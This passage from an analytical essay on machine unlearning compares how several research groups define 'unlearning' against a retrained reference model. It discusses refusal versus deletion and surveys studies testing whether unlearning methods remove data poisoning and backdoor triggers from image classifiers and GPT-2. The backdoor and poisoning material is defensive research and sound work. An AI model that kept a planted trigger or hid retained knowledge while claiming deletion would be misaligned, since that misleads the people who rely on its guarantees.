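The most practical objection is that nobody can retrain a frontier model for each request. Yoon and colleagues answer that a goal doesn't change because it is hard to reach. They suggest, as one proxy, the last version of the model saved before the forget set entered training. This version may be close to the right reference if the forget set entered in the final stage, but if it entered early, the saved version also lacks everything the model learned afterwards. A large difference between the saved version and the unlearned model would then be weak evidence about the forget set.

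Even a model perfectly retrained without the data may not behave as the person who requested unlearning wanted. It may invent an answer because it no longer has the evidence, or give the right answer because other documents contain it. Yoon and colleagues consider both outcomes correct. Under their definition, unlearning guarantees neither a true answer nor a refusal, so a developer who wants the model to refuse has a different goal and should state that goal.

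This reply is consistent, but it weakens their argument about misleading names. If a company told Edda Marlow that it had unlearned her interview, she would probably expect the model to stop naming her birthplace, but a strictly unlearned model would still name it 60% of the time. The strict usage keeps researchers from mistaking a model's silence for deletion, but it can still mislead the public about what the model will say.

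One compromise would be to call all of these methods "unlearning" but add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this reasonable if each qualifier has its own guarantee and evidence. Triantafillou and colleagues are more sceptical of the similar pair "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", because these terms could describe either the algorithm's input or its result. An algorithm given a set of documents might change nothing, remove the influence of those documents alone, or remove a whole concept, and it is unclear whether "data unlearning" covers all three. Defining each qualifier by a reference model would answer both concerns, since "unlearning relative to a model retrained without these documents" describes a result.

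A last suggestion is that authors can use any word they like if each paper states its problem. Triantafillou and colleagues reply that a shared vocabulary would help researchers transfer findings between papers. Their example is Li and colleagues' discovery that a model may paraphrase an answer after NPO has suppressed the original sentence. It is unclear whether NPO failed, because nobody had settled whether it was meant to untrain one sentence or remove the fact. This example is a better argument for stating the problem clearly than for using any particular word. Triantafillou and colleagues also call on authors to state precisely which problem they target, which is most of what the suggestion proposes.

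### When the forget set taught a general ability

The strict definition is hardest to accept when the unwanted data made the model better at something people value. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who, without permission, trains a model on step-by-step mathematical solutions generated by another company's model. The training improves the developer's model at mathematics in general, and the other company then demands that the developer make it unlearn the solutions.

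The table gives invented percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Problems from the solutions | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 60 |
| Retrained without the solutions | 40 | 35 |
| Trained to refuse the listed problems | 0 | 60 |

The third model would score well on most benchmarks, since it reveals none of the forbidden solutions and keeps its general ability. By the strict definition, it scores 25 points too high on new problems. The retrained model lacks this extra ability, which shows that the solutions still influence the third model. The third model also scores 40 points too low on the listed problems, because a model that never saw their solutions would still solve some of them.

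Yoon and colleagues therefore ask for tests on problems unlike those in the forget set, and stress that these differ from ordinary tests of usefulness. A high score on new mathematics problems normally counts in a model's favour, but here it counts against the claim of unlearning, to the extent that it exceeds the retrained model's score. If the original model scored 60% and the retrained model would have reached 58% from its other training data, the correct loss would be 2 points, and a method that cut the score to 35% would have removed far too much.

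The other company has a good reason to insist on this standard. It probably doesn't care whether the model can recite particular solutions, because the developer gained a model that is better at mathematics. The developer could later train on licensed solutions and recover the ability legitimately. The right reference would then be a model trained on the remaining data plus the licensed solutions.

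Other researchers treat the loss of reasoning as damage. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) studies models that write out intermediate steps before answering. It found that RMU left sensitive information in those steps even when it removed that information from the final answer. RMU also significantly lowered scores on difficult mathematics and science tests, and NPO reduced them to zero. The paper aims to remove the sensitive information while preserving the ability to reason. That aim fits the strict definition if the model learned to reason from other data, which seems likely when the target is sensitive facts. If the forget set consisted of the reasoning examples, a method designed to preserve the ability would no longer be unlearning in Yoon and colleagues' sense.

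Concept removal doesn't fit this case well, since mathematical reasoning is probably too general to have a well-defined set of training examples. Triantafillou and colleagues could still call the request untraining, because the unauthorised solutions are a definite set of examples, even though they affect the model's answers to many others.

### Poisoned data as a test

Poisoned training data make a good test because the attacker wants to change the model's behaviour rather than make it memorise the altered examples. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) poisoned a data set, trained a model on it and measured the harm. They then gave an unlearning method every poisoned example as its forget set and measured the harm again. Because the forget set was complete, untraining and concept removal had the same correct result, so the test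 is valid under both definitions of unlearning.

The researchers tested eight methods on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and on GPT-2, a language model, fine-tuned to judge film reviews. They altered 1.5% of the examples in most experiments and up to 2.5% in some. Each method could use up to 10% of the original training computation. One attack aimed to lower accuracy on all images. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly after ten passes of unlearning, compared with retraining.

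| Model | 1.5% poisoned | 2.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model, unchanged | 81.7 | 69.6 |
| Retrained on clean images | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Further training on clean images | 87.7 | 86.7 |
| SCRUB | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2 | 63.8 |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 49.9 | 43.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The last three methods left the model worse than if nothing had been done, and gradient ascent reduced its accuracy to chance across ten classes. Training for longer on clean images came within 3 points of the retrained model. Judged by this attack alone, this extra training would look like an approximation to unlearning that needs little compute.

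The other attacks changed that picture. Further training on clean images typically failed against a targeted attack, which makes the model misclassify particular images. It also failed against an attack that Pawelczyk and colleagues designed to leave a trace without affecting accuracy. They added random noise ξ to some images z and then calculated, for each one,

I(z) = ⟨g(z), ξ(z)⟩ / (σ · ‖g(z)‖)

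Here g(z) lists how the model's loss on the clean image changes with each pixel, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. These values follow a bell curve centred on 0 if the noise had no influence on the model, and centred above 0 if it did. With 750 poisoned images, chance rarely moves the average by more than about 0.1, so the auditor can detect even a small shift and needs only one trained model.

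Most of the methods looked successful under a standard membership inference attack, but none fully removed the noise's influence. They therefore fail under the strict definition of unlearning. A policy about outputs, however, gives no reason to remove the noise, because no user would notice it in the model's answers.

Results also varied by model. Gradient ascent reduced the effects of targeted and noise attacks on the image classifier, but less so on GPT-2. Based on experiments with simple linear models, Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison is hard to remove because it moves the weights further than ordinary data do, and in directions that ordinary data barely affect. If a weight responds only to an attacker's pattern, clean images produce no gradient to correct it.

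Later evidence is more mixed. *MUBox* (2025) also tested methods on CIFAR-10 with all the poisoned examples identified. When the attacker had planted a trigger in 5,000 images, most methods disabled it and kept accuracy high, but five did not. When the attacker had changed labels instead, four methods raised accuracy on ordinary images but failed to unlearn the poisoned data. Existing methods can therefore undo some attacks, but a disabled trigger is weaker evidence of unlearning than a match with a retrained model, because other effects of the poisoned examples may remain.

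When developers have identified only some of the poisoned data, the same model can count as unlearned under one definition and not under the other. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) build on Goel and colleagues' finding that retraining without the known poisoned examples brings the trigger back. They improved on Selective Synaptic Dampening, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. If their method removes the trigger completely, it counts as unlearning under Triantafillou and colleagues' definition. Under Yoon and colleagues' stricter definition, with only the known examples as the forget set, it does not, because the correct model would still have the trigger. The stricter definition would be the wrong guide to what developers should want here, but Yoon and colleagues don't propose it as one. A developer can accept their definition, still prefer the model without the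 trigger, and call the method something other than unlearning.

### Five methods under four vocabularies

The evidence a method needs depends on what its developer claims for it. The table gives the usual or most natural claim for each method.

| Method | Claim | Reference | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The forget set had no influence | None needed, since it is the reference | A reliable record of the training data |
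| Gradient ascent | Training has reversed the forget set's influence | Retrained model or a stated proxy | Similar answers, general abilities and speed of relearning |
| RMU | The model has lost hazardous knowledge | Model trained without hazardous texts | Low scores on varied questions, including after training on related facts |
| Refusal training | The model declines certain questions | A written policy | Refusals however users ask, and normal answers to nearby questions |
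| Output filter | The system does not show certain content | A written policy | Attacks on the whole system, and a count of harmless answers blocked |

The next table shows how each position would describe the same five methods. Some entries are inferences, because none of the papers discusses all five in these terms.

| Method | Yoon and colleagues | Triantafillou and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
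|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Exact unlearning | Untraining, and also unlearning if the forget set is complete | Exact unlearning | The ideal to approximate |
| Gradient ascent | Suppression | Undecided | Unlearning | Removal-intended, but acts as suppression |
| RMU | Obfuscation | An attempt at unlearning | Unlearning | Suppression-intended |
| Refusal training | Refusal | Neither, unless it matches a reference | Unlearning | Suppression-intended |
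| Output filter | Inference-time intervention | Neither | Unlearning in a weak sense | Suppression-intended |

The entries describe typical uses, and the same algorithm may need a different name on a different forget set. Yoon and colleagues define unlearning by its outcome, so gradient ascent would qualify if someone showed that it matched retraining for a certain forget set. Deeb and Roger's results for gradient ascent came close to this with invented birthdays, but not with real historical dates.

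The strict position seems inconsistent in how it treats filters and similar interventions. Yoon and colleagues allow researchers to measure distance from the retrained model by behaviour instead of weights, yet they rule out inference-time methods because these leave the weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues describe a method that detects forbidden prompts and corrupts their numerical representation before the model processes them. On several tasks, its outputs closely resembled those of a retrained model. If only behaviour is measured, this method could meet the strict definition without removing anything from the model.

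Yoon and colleagues could close the gap by requiring the match to hold after further training and compression, which they already recommend as tests. A model behind a filter would then fail once someone removed the filter. This requirement would also exclude Lee and colleagues' matched model, which relearned Korean quickly. Triantafillou and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing distributions of weights, but their standard is even harder to check.

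### Which part of the dispute is about words?

A model could match one retrained without the 500 toxic comments and still write toxic comments. Yoon and Triantafillou and their colleagues can agree on every part of that description, which doesn't use the word "unlearning". They can also agree that the model might satisfy someone who wrote one of the comments and wants their data gone, but would not satisfy a safety team, so their disagreement over whether to call it unlearning is verbal.

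The four positions use different terms, but all use a retrained model as a reference point. Yoon and colleagues and Triantafillou and colleagues define success by comparison with a retrained model, although they may remove different examples before retraining. Liu and colleagues describe retraining as the gold standard in the literature on deleting data. Ren and colleagues define unlearning in general as closeness to a retrained model's outputs, and they apply this definition to the methods they class as suppression too. The positions differ mainly in how far a method may fall short of matching a retrained model and still be called unlearning.

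The choice of word has practical effects, but arguing about the meaning of "learning" won't settle whether a method works. Whether RMU leaves hazardous knowledge in the weights is a factual question, as is whether a model kept the mathematics it learned from unauthorised solutions. RMU leaks the same amount whether it is called "unlearning" or "obfuscation". Researchers can also describe methods accurately without the strict vocabulary. Lee and colleagues, for example, call standard techniques unlearning methods and state in the same paper that these techniques suppress unwanted abilities.

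The strict usage is more appropriate when a paper or company speaks of deleting data, because it is older and readers will expect the guarantee that goes with it. For everyone else, Yoon and colleagues give a rule in their slides: "Name it — don't claim deletion." Concept removal needs a name too, and "untraining" is a clear term for the narrower goal, but reversing the established meaning of "unlearning" would at first add to the confusion. Until researchers agree, a qualifier tied to a reference model or a written policy can convey most of what a single word is meant to convey under either proposal.

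### Can a method count as unlearning without a target?

A developer can use "unlearning" as the name of a technique without specifying a target. Saying that someone ran an unlearning algorithm on three chapters by Stephen King doesn't imply that it worked. Saying that the model has unlearned King does claim success, and under all four positions that claim can't be true or false until someone defines success. Yoon and colleagues need a forget set, and Triantafillou and colleagues need a concept definite enough to have a complete set of examples. Liu and colleagues take a broad view but still require a target and a boundary around it, and they complain that earlier work often leaves the boundary unclear. Ren and colleagues need to know which data to leave out of the ideal model.

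Choosing the target after seeing the result doesn't justify a claim of unlearning. Suppose the changed model has lost King's plots, still imitates his style and has become worse at ghost stories by other authors. The developer could then announce that the aim was to remove King's plots and weaken horror fiction. That description might be accurate, and new tests could confirm it, but it wouldn't be evidence that the method can do what someone asks of it, because the developer could have written a matching description for any other result.

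Testers can sometimes show that a model has failed to meet even a vague request. If the model continues a page of *The Shining* word for word, it has failed under any reasonable reading of "forget Stephen King" that includes his books. Occasionally, what counts as success is also the same under every plausible reading, as it was for Dorian's request. For King it depends on the reading, so testers can't show that a model has forgotten him until someone chooses one.
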